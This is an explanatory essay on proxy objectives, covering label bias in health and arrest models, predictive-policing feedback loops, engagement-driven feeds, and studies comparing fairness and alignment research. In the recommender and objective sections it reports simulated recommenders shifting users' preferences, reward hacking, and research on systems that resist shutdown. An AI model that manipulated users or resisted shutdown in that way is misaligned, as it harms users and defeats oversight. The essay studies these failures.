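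Whether this happens in a real city depends on how much crime differs between districts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county and trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and number of past arrests, as many common risk tools do, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who reoffended, or can tell from the arrest data how area is linked to crime, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about that link. Adding location made the predictions of reoffending worse if people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and better if they offended sufficiently more.

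The researchers checked the idea against health outcomes, using synthetic patient data released with the hospital audit. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 variables and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients. Leaving features out can therefore partly make up for a bad label, though someone has to know which ones to leave out.

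The usual advice to include all available information holds when the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, because extra information then generally improves predictions of both.

### Patrols that produce their own labels

Unlike the predictions in these examples, police forecasts can affect their own labels, because officers find crime where the forecast sends them and the officers' reports become the next training data. Lenders and employers have a similar problem, since they see outcomes only for the people they accepted.

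*To Predict and Serve?* (Kristian Lum and William Isaac, 2016) simulated this loop for drug crime in Oakland, California. The simulation used PredPol, a commercial product that assumes each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does aftershocks. To estimate the true pattern of drug use, Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population from public health surveys. As police found more drug crime where the program sent them, its predictions moved away from the true pattern and kept sending patrols back to the same places. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes these as predominantly Black neighborhoods.

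*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a much simpler model. An urn holds red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B, one for each recorded crime. Each morning, the police draw a ball, put it back and send their one officer to the neighborhood it represents. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

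Suppose the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting mix and early luck. With one ball of each color at the start, every split is equally likely, so the police could send 80 percent of patrols to one neighborhood for years even though its crime rate is no higher than the other's.

The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ at all. If patrols have a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11 percent chance on each visit to B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100 percent. B gains slightly more balls per visit on average, which leads to more visits and so to more balls.

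The urn approaches its limit slowly, over a longer period than any police department would run it. On average, whenever the number of A's balls grows by some factor, the number of B's grows by that factor to the power 1.1. If both start with 100 recorded crimes, B has about 200,000 by the time A has 100,000, and A still gets a third of the patrols.

The process is faster with the Oakland data because the records were more lopsided before any algorithm used them. Ensign and colleagues compared the area with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 incidents, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. A department that patrolled in proportion to drug use would send 61 percent of its officers to the first area. In simulations of the urn model over 1,000 days, with old records gradually dropping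 out of the data, the loop increased the skew until all officers were sent there.

Reports from residents greatly weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose reports are accurate and carry the same weight as the crimes officers find. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the paper's formula then gives neighborhood A 46.4 percent of patrols, close to the correct 47.6 percent. Ensign and colleagues stress that this share is still wrong, and the error grows as the neighborhoods' crime rates move apart. But the loop sends nearly all patrols to one neighborhood only when hardly anyone reports the crime, which is more true of drug use than of burglary.

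The researchers also propose a correction. If police spend 90 percent of their time in A and 10 percent in B, the department should randomly discard 90 percent of the crimes that officers find in A and 10 percent of those they find in B. The remaining records are equivalent to spending 9 percent of patrol time in each place, so they reflect the crime rates and not the patrols. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio without any change to the program.

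### Why the hospital's repair doesn't carry over to crime

The filter works only if an officer who visits a neighborhood finds crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and say their solutions might not work without it. If officers search more people in A than in B on each visit, A will have more recorded crimes per patrol. Discarding records according to patrol time removes the feedback but leaves this label bias in place.

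The hospital researchers removed label bias by training on another column of the same data. Police records have no column that would do this, because undetected crimes are never entered. Convictions are the obvious alternative to arrests, but they depend on an arrest, so a department could switch from one to the other without measuring crime any better.

Researchers can sometimes measure offending without relying on police records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movement to estimate speeding in different neighborhoods, and found that police issued tickets at different rates for the same amount of speeding. Another study used surveys and ethnographic observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. Such studies can show that an arrest label is biased, and by roughly how much, but they rarely provide the individual outcomes needed to train a risk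 score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest getting the true outcome for a small sample where possible, and otherwise checking how much the choice of features depends on assumptions about the missing data.

### Value as something to measure

Undetected crimes did happen, but it is less clear what a feed's missing label would be, because a person may have no settled view of how much they valued a post. Social scientists call such quantities constructs, other examples being intelligence and political ideology, and judge measurements of them by their construct validity.

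Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this approach to fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Milli and colleagues, in their work on Twitter's "See less often" button, summarize the paper as arguing that many harms from computer systems result directly from a mismatch between a construct and how designers measure it. For example, a measure of socioeconomic status might include income but leave out wealth. Using cost to measure need, or arrests to measure crime, creates the same kind of mismatch. The approach shifts attention from a model's accuracy to the earlier choice of measure, and requires designers to say what they were trying to measure.

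Milli and colleagues worked this out for a recommender. Besides tying value to the button, they drew a diagram of how value and users' actions on a notification influence one another. Three days of data were then enough to estimate the probability of value given each action.

The estimates depended heavily on the diagram. A version that treated all actions as independent of one another, given the notification's value, produced mostly negative probabilities, which are impossible. In the next version, a click lowered the chance that the user valued the notification from an assumed 50 percent to 32 percent. The researchers realized that people often open a notification to find out what it is before pressing the button, which made clicks look like a sign of dislike. When they added that link to the diagram and used the same data, a click raised the chance to 65 percent and a reply raised it to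 93 percent.

The method's weak point is that the researchers preferred the final version because its results matched their expectations about which actions signal value, so the match can't count as independent support for those expectations. They acknowledge that they examined only one of the five kinds of validity evidence in the handbook they follow, which is whether the parts of the model relate to one another as theory predicts. The other four concern whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether people act for the assumed reasons, whether the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and what happens when someone uses it. People's reasons matter even for an apparently clear signal, since Twitter users sometimes "favorited" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

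### A user with two selves

The measurement approach tries to infer value from behavior more carefully. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask when behavior reflects what users value at all. They assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, to find out whether engagement would mislead even that platform.

In their model, the user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, but it can leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1. They call p the content's "moreishness", after food that makes people want one more bite. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with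 probability q. For every item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average that are worth the time, and then p/(1 − p) more that are not. This gives:

expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When p is 0, more watching means a happier user as long as v and W stay fixed. Otherwise, whether more watching means a happier user depends on why people watch more. The table sets W at 1 and q at 0.8. In the third column, v stays at 3 as the platform makes its content more moreish. In the last column, moreish content is also better, and v equals 3 + p.

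| Moreishness p | Items watched | Net value, quality fixed | Net value, quality rising with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |

The platform can observe only the second column, which is the same in both cases. If quality is fixed, users lose from the first increase in moreishness. If quality rises with moreishness, they gain until p is about 0.55 and then lose, which is overoptimization as defined earlier. In both cases, the setting that maximizes watching leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. Beyond that point, system 2 expects a visit to be a waste of time and the user quits. With quality fixed, watching peaks at 15 items a session just before the user quits, which happens just above p = 0.91.

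Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the most valuable for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best outcome available. They compare the case where maximizing engagement fails users to serving guests potato chips, and the case where it works to serving them salad. A host can't distinguish the two cases by watching how much the guests eat.

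A company could tell them apart with a little more data. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay, or survey them to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. It could also watch for sessions getting longer while the number of visitors falls.

The model limits harm by assuming that system 2 correctly predicts how a visit will go, so on average nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. In practice, people who underestimate how long they will scroll can end up worse off. The model also assumes that system 2's judgment reflects what the user really wants, which the survey evidence on feeds supports only in part. And it keeps preferences fixed, although models of addictive goods usually allow past consumption to change later enjoyment.

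### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender can raise future engagement by predicting people's tastes better, or by shifting their tastes toward content that reliably gets clicks. Training it to maximize a user's total clicks over a year would reward shifting their tastes, even if no engineer had thought of doing so, whereas training it only to get the next click would not.

David Krueger and colleagues, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), showed in a toy environment that the incentive can also appear indirectly. When they added an outer layer of training that selected for performance over time, some learning algorithms began to improve their scores by changing their simulated users. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), used past behavior to forecast how a recommender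 would shift preferences before it was deployed, then penalized shifts outside a range they treated as safe. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still produced engagement. Choosing the range still requires a view on which changes of taste are harmless.

Both papers demonstrate the incentive only in simulations, so they don't establish that any company's feed responds to it. The experiment on X showed that an algorithm changed whom people followed, but did not show that the algorithm was exploiting the change.

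*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a recommender's effects on a whole society. Users in a network repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors, each either cooperating or defecting, and they tend to copy neighbors who are doing well. A user connected to a defector may ask the recommender for a new neighbor. Carvalho measured engagement by these requests and social good by the final share of cooperators, then used reinforcement learning to train recommenders to maximize one or the other.

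The engagement maximizers usually left few cooperators, but in a network of 30 users the best of them left about half the population cooperating, which was high compared with other strategies. Engagement and cooperation conflict largely because of how engagement is defined. Only dissatisfied users ask for new neighbors, so a society of cooperators would stop asking. This definition suits a feed that counts angry replies, but it poorly represents one that counts the minutes people spend on videos they enjoy.

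Training took too much computation for networks of 1,000 users, so Carvalho used simple rules as stand-ins. The stand-in for an aligned system recommended random cooperators, and 52 percent of users ended up cooperating. The stand-in for an engagement maximizer recommended anyone at random, and 6 percent did. With no recommender, users picked from their neighbors' neighbors, and cooperation died out. When users could switch recommenders, the aligned one spread from a tenth of the population to a little over half, and 47 percent of users ended up cooperating. Carvalho presents the simulation mainly as a demonstration of how to compare objectives, which is the right use for it, because users in the single-recommender experiments can't leave as real users do.

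### An alignment theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts from the concerns of alignment research but calls content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of the problem. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but all of them use up a shared resource, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The robot pursues the same objective forever and gets as close to the maximum as possible.

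Their worked example is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows an invented run under these rules, with no attribute allowed below zero.

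| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, small losses in diversity and well-being bring large gains in revenue and quality, and everyone is better off. Later, further gains are small and require large losses. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by nearly 2.

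Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. That level may be tolerable, as it is in the table. Their main theorem is that optimizing an incomplete proxy will push the human's utility below any given level, however low, if the missing attributes can fall far enough and if gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in others. The result can fail without the second condition. If the human would always trade one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, and the resource allowed exchange at the same rate, the robot could reduce well-being forever without making the human any worse off.

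Many feeds violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Companies change their objectives, as YouTube and Facebook did, and users leave. Real rankings may also still have room to improve on every measure at once, as the long reranking experiment suggested for X. The theorem therefore applies more closely to a much better optimizer, which would already have made those improvements, than to current feeds. The paper also shows that the human can do better by updating the proxy as conditions change, and it recommends treating the design of objectives as a continuing process.

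The theorem concerns proxies that leave something out entirely. Other results concern how much harm a small error can do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose reward is correct except for a small bonus for reaching a useful intermediate step, worth a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to a state where it spends a long time earning little, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, however small, a catastrophic proxy exists. The proof doesn't show that an engineer is likely to choose such a proxy. The paper calls the one it constructs "not particularly natural" and says the most natural proxies will probably be well aligned if the error is small.

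### Label bias and overoptimization

Unlike overoptimization, label bias causes unfairness even when the proxy is only weakly optimized. In the example of the two patient groups, a patient in group B needs 25 percent more illness than a patient in group A to get the same cost score, whether the program has 1,000 places or ten.

Reducing the number of places changes who gets in. When patients are ranked by a perfect forecast of cost, group B gets 40 percent of 1,000 places, 25 percent of 400 and none of 200. But the patients chosen also become sicker on average, with 7.9, 9.25 and 9.5 conditions respectively. Stricter selection by cost still yields people in greater need, though never as well as ranking by need would, and it never makes the program as a whole worse. In the four-attribute feed, further optimization eventually does make things worse, so someone who stopped the optimizer halfway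 would have been better off than someone who let it finish.

The hospital and arrest cases therefore only loosely resemble the failures that worry alignment researchers. Both result from a misspecified objective, but the harm in the hospital and arrest cases doesn't require a powerful optimizer. The models of feeds resemble those failures much more closely, because a proxy that helps users when optimized weakly can hurt them when optimized strongly.

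Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Adding location to an arrest model improves its predictions of arrests, the proxy, but can worsen its predictions of crime, even though the underlying fault is label bias. Patrol feedback gets worse with repetition even if the forecasting method doesn't change. In the two-selves model with fixed quality, engagement is a bad guide from the start, so there is no early stage at which optimizing it is safe.

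An auditor who can measure the true outcome for a sample of people can detect label bias in a system as it runs today, but overoptimization may cause no detectable harm until the system optimizes the proxy harder. If moreish content is also better, a platform that raised p from 0 to 0.5 and surveyed its users would find that more engagement had made them better off. The survey would be correct, but if the platform used it to justify raising p to 0.9, the value of a visit would fall by half.

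## What publication records show about fairness and alignment researchers

Fairness and alignment researchers have both studied what goes wrong when a system optimizes a proxy, and they often describe the same fault in different words. Publication records can show how often the two groups write papers together and mention each other. But the people who compile these counts use broader categories. "AI ethics" includes privacy, labor and copyright as well as fairness, and "AI safety" includes attacks on chatbots and errors on unusual inputs as well as alignment.

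### Who writes papers with whom

The largest count comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language technology, and the other three, including FAccT, specialized in ethics or safety. They listed keywords for ethics and for safety and kept the papers that matched at least one. A language model then discarded papers whose main topic was neither, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

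The keywords also determined each paper's field. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 as mixed. Each author got a label the same way, based on all of their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two authors from the same field. It was 83.1 percent overall. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 percent went to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent.

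The overall figure is higher than either field's because a link between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. At these percentages, 469 of every 1,000 links are between safety authors, 362 are between ethics authors and 169 are between the fields. That puts 831 links within a field. If field had nothing to do with who works together, there would be about 500, and the difference is much too large to be chance.

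### The authors who used both vocabularies

Of those 4,564 authors, 51 percent were mixed. Roytburg and Miller did not count links between two mixed authors as links within a third group, which would have raised the overall figure for a reason unrelated to separation. The breakdown of the 1,000 links, which uses only two groups, reproduces the published 83.1 percent exactly, and the same method reproduces the other nine sets of figures in the study's main table within rounding.

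Roytburg and Miller also can't have left out the mixed authors, because there would then be no links between the fields. A pure safety author has no papers with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none with a safety keyword, so the two can't have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps the one whose keywords that author used more, although they don't describe this step.

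That weakens their claim that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Some, and possibly most, of the 831 links within a field involve people who have used both vocabularies but favor the same one as their co-author.

Mixed authors are also much more common among people who publish more. Only 9 percent of people with a single paper were mixed. Some mixed authors may have a real interest in both fields, but the keyword lists make it easy to be classified as mixed. For example, "explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, but many papers use both words for much the same thing.

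The method itself produces some of the homophily, because co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together. Two people who have published only with each other will always have the same label, whatever they wrote about. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by reassigning the labels at random among the authors and measuring homophily again. This removes the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1 percent comes from that connection. They also don't compare ethics and safety with any other pair of neighboring fields. If researchers in computer vision and language technology were just as separate, 83.1 percent would be unremarkable.

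Homophily fell to 71.2 percent overall, and to 46.5 percent for safety papers, when Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author instead of linking authors who shared a paper. Some people evidently publish in both fields, even if they do so with different colleagues.

### Whether a few people hold the fields together

According to the study's abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller (2026) repeat this claim in the conference proceedings version. In the results section, the 5 percent refers to authors, not papers. Of the shortest co-author chains connecting a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, 88.1 percent pass through the best-connected 5 percent of authors.

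When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the divide between ethics and safety. A similar pattern appears within safety research alone. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 hand-picked safety papers. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10 percent of all authors, but over 60 percent of the quarter who most often connected others.

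Distance in the co-authorship network is better evidence of a divide. The table shows how many pairs of authors are connected through co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels were random, 21.5 percent of the pairs in the last column would be connected within five steps, so the fields are further apart than they would be by chance. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a given safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers are loosely connected among themselves, which accounts for some of their distance from safety researchers.

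### What the keywords and conferences leave out

The study's safety list includes "Goodhart's law", "reward hacking" and "objective misspecification", while its ethics list includes "racial bias", "disparate impact" and "predictive policing". A paper about a badly chosen label would therefore count as ethics if it discussed racial bias, and as safety if it discussed Goodhart's law. This makes the study poorly suited to finding people in the two fields who work on the same problem under different names. The hospital audit, for example, would have counted as ethics, although its central finding was about the software's objective.

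The audit isn't in the data because it was a journal article from 2019. Passi and Barocas's fieldwork was also published a year too early to be included. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer reviewed, and so missed much of what alignment researchers write in company reports and on online forums.

The study largely leaves out recommender researchers. The twelve conferences it covers don't include RecSys, their main one, and its published keyword lists don't mention recommender systems. A paper on feeds could still be included through terms such as "political polarization" or "attention economy", both on the ethics list. If people who work on recommenders tend to collaborate with both fields, the study overstates the separation, but nobody has counted how many do.

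### How often papers mention the other field

Researchers can read and use each other's work without writing together, so co-authorship may miss some of the contact between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers contain. Their ethics collection has all 1,775 papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences since both began in 2018. Their safety collection has 1,780 papers, drawn from an earlier set of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

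| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Combine ideas from both with little discussion of the other field's positions | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Combine ideas from both and engage with those positions | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Engage with the other field mainly to oppose it | 1.48% | 0.34% |

The remaining 95.4 percent of papers scored low on both scales, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call them disengaged. They describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields, but their scores show only that a paper is silent about those tensions, not whether the silence was deliberate. A paper on error rates in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss the loss of human control over AI, yet it gets the same label as one whose authors avoided the subject on purpose.

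Open hostility is rare in this literature. Only 32 papers were confrontational, 26 from ethics and 6 from safety. An ethics paper was over four times as likely as a safety paper to reject the other field's approach, but only about one ethics paper in 70 did so. Researchers may be more combative on social media and in the forums where alignment researchers argue, which the collection leaves out.

These small categories depend on difficult judgments. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing. Their sample included only 100 randomly chosen disengaged papers. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly,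 its error rate could still be up to about 3 percent. That would be some 100 misfiled papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 papers in the other three categories.

Researchers in the two fields engage with each other most over what an AI system should aim for. Methods for learning an objective from human judgments came up in 37.5 percent of the confrontational papers, 25.4 percent of the papers that engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both, and 10.1 percent of the disengaged papers. In some of the confrontational papers, researchers question whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target, a problem close to choosing a label for a feed.

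The two fields may also be moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of titles and abstracts in the two collections has become more similar, mainly because safety papers have grown more like ethics papers. They warn that the recent convergence may simply reflect researchers' use of AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

### What each field writes about

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics in the conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021, and that accountability became more common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later and larger collection shows the same emphasis. One of them read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three risk categories and three kinds of remedy. The most common risk in the ethics list, with 843 papers, was bias in automated decision-making. This category includes bias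 from any source, so it doesn't show how often researchers traced a harm to the choice of label.

By this count, work on feeds is a small part of the ethics literature. Only 44 papers dealt with assessing the impact of recommender algorithms, and 19 with polarization and echo chambers. This is another sign that much of the evidence about feeds comes from outside the two conferences.

On the safety side, 145 papers dealt with misidentified or misspecified goals and rewards, and 97 with reward hacking. The largest category, poor modeling choices, had 282 papers, so proxy objectives are a regular topic in safety research but not the main one. There were 37 papers on systems that improve themselves and 34 on systems that resist being shut down. Many of the papers labeled "safety" are ordinary engineering research, partly because reviewers define the field broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025),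 a systematic review, examined which risks safety papers address at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The separation these studies measure is therefore not simply between people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction.

Ethics and safety papers still use different vocabularies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "disparity" and "injustice" among the words found almost only in ethics papers, and "catastrophic" among those found almost only in safety papers. Researchers from the two fields could agree on how a proxy fails and still use different words for the result.

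### What AI researchers worry about

If the two fields reflected two sets of worries, surveys might show experts dividing into two camps. The newest one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm from 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8 percent
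- centralization of power, 23.5 percent
- disinformation and influence, 22.1 percent
- loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6 percent
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6 percent

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent, and the leading concern got only about twice that. The list includes both harms that ethics researchers study and harms that safety researchers study, but the totals don't show whether the same experts chose both kinds. Two opposed camps of similar size could produce the same totals as a single group with varied concerns.

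*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the central concepts of safety research, and that those who knew least about the field were the least concerned about catastrophe. Understanding the arguments may make people more worried, but it is just as plausible that people who find the idea far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The survey covered AI experts in general, so it doesn't show which explanation applies to fairness researchers.

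### Why the fields are separate

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", because the fields remain separate even though their themes overlap. But they measured only who wrote with whom. They didn't examine researchers' universities, employers or funding, or ask anyone why they chose their collaborators. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more cautiously suggest that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation, and point out that their study leaves these out.

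Different values are another possible cause. Researchers can measure the values that papers express. The thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes how annotators marked each value promoted in more than 3,500 sentences from 100 highly cited machine learning papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) automates this kind of analysis but leaves for future work whether values correlate with co-authorship patterns. Until someone tests that, the link between researchers' values and their choice of co-authors is a guess.

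Several simpler explanations would also account for this network. People tend to write with colleagues in their own department or laboratory, and an expert in discrimination law and an expert in reinforcement learning need different collaborators even if they admire each other's work. Citation counts would add information, but *What holds AI safety together?* omits them, partly because it is often hard to tell whether a citation is praise or criticism. None of these counts can show whether a fairness researcher considered and rejected the alignment account of proxies or never came across it. The reasons researchers gave in their own writing are better evidence on that point.

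## Why fairness researchers called these failures injustice

Fairness researchers came to the problem of badly chosen targets through employment law, at a time when few people connected alignment research with ordinary software. Some who later knew both vocabularies still preferred the word "injustice", so this history is only part of the explanation.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), Solon Barocas, who studied data mining, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, asked how US employment law would treat a hiring model that discriminates unintentionally. They posted the paper in August 2014, and the California Law Review published it in 2016. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil quoted the early abstract in an October 2014 post on her blog, mathbabe, also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In the abstract, Barocas and Selbst complained that scholars and policymakers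 had worried almost exclusively about companies using data mining to hide deliberate discrimination. They wanted to show how "innocent choices" could do the same damage.

In July 2015, Barocas and Selbst took the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination. Their *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) starts with an employer who wants "good" employees. Before data mining can begin, someone has to define "good" as something measurable. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and some definitions may exclude more members of a protected group than others. Designers who want to avoid this effect therefore have to consider it from the start.

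The testimony describes other ways to reach the same result. Training examples may record prejudiced decisions or include too few people from some groups. Employers may rely on the reputation of an applicant's college, which reveals little about skill. A useful input may also correlate with race. The company Evolv found that distance from work was one of the best predictors of who would quit, but dropped it because Americans of different races tend to live in different neighborhoods. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst use "proxies" for such inputs, not for the target.

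Their point about defining "good" is a version of the objective claim. They circulated it almost two years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (June 2016), the paper that did most to connect alignment research with ordinary machine learning, so they can't have been rejecting that paper.

Alignment research is older than Barocas and Selbst's paper, though. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that a very capable machine with a badly specified goal could be disastrous, came out a month before they posted it, so the dates don't prove that no alignment account was available to them. Their text is better evidence of why they wrote about discrimination, because it names the view they opposed, that the main danger came from employers hiding deliberate discrimination. Their vocabulary also suited their audience, because a civil rights agency can act on a finding of discrimination,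 and in 2015 no agency had comparable power over a misspecified objective.

This accounts for the first use of the word, but not for its survival among researchers who had read both literatures.

### What comparing groups reveals

Barocas and Selbst warned the EEOC that when a model learns from biased data, "standard tests of validity will report good performance". O'Neil doubted that companies would notice the problem. In her experience of advertising, modelers checked only whether profits had gone up and didn't measure how their models affected people.

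Researchers who suspect discrimination have a reason to compare groups when nobody else is doing so. In the hospital audit, that comparison showed that the label was flawed, but only because the researchers also had data on the patients' health.

The method cannot detect a fault that harms all groups equally. For example, a feed that wastes an hour of every user's evening produces no gap between groups. This may be one reason fairness researchers produced most of the evidence on label bias, while much of the evidence on feeds came from elsewhere.

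US law then gave some of the people on the wrong side of a gap a way to complain. The doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which was itself about a bad proxy. A power company required employees to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test, and the Supreme Court found that neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Both kept out Black workers. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had intended to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

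1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Barocas and Selbst saw that the second step could apply to the choice of target. A court would ask whether the trait an employer was trying to predict mattered to the job, regardless of how the employer predicted it. An employer could therefore be liable for "improper care in problem specification", even if the model was accurate.

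Barocas and Selbst expected many disparate impact claims to fail. Once a court accepts the target, the model only has to predict it reasonably well, which data mining is designed to do. A worker may be unable to name a better alternative if nobody can tell which part of the process caused the disparity. An employer who bought the software from someone else can hardly be said to "refuse" to fix it. Courts could demand strict necessity, but Barocas and Selbst thought that would nearly end the use of data mining in hiring. They called disparate impact the "best doctrinal hope" for data mining's victims, but didn't think it was a very good one.

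### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal enforcement against disparate impact has since weakened. In 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", and agencies have been changing their rules area by area. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped the doctrine for lending in April 2026. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the Federal Trade Commission did the same in August and stopped enforcing the terms of three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

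The central document for hiring is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the EEOC in June. The office concluded that unequal effects can create liability only when they point strongly to intentional discrimination. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office also presumes that ordinary selection procedures, including aptitude tests, are related to the job.

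On this reading, careless problem specification would rarely lead to liability, because only a target with "no plausible job-relatedness" would fail, and few targets are that bad. Sales figures are plausibly related to being a good salesperson, and the hospital's cost label was plausibly related to need. Such labels are still wrong in a way that disadvantages one group.

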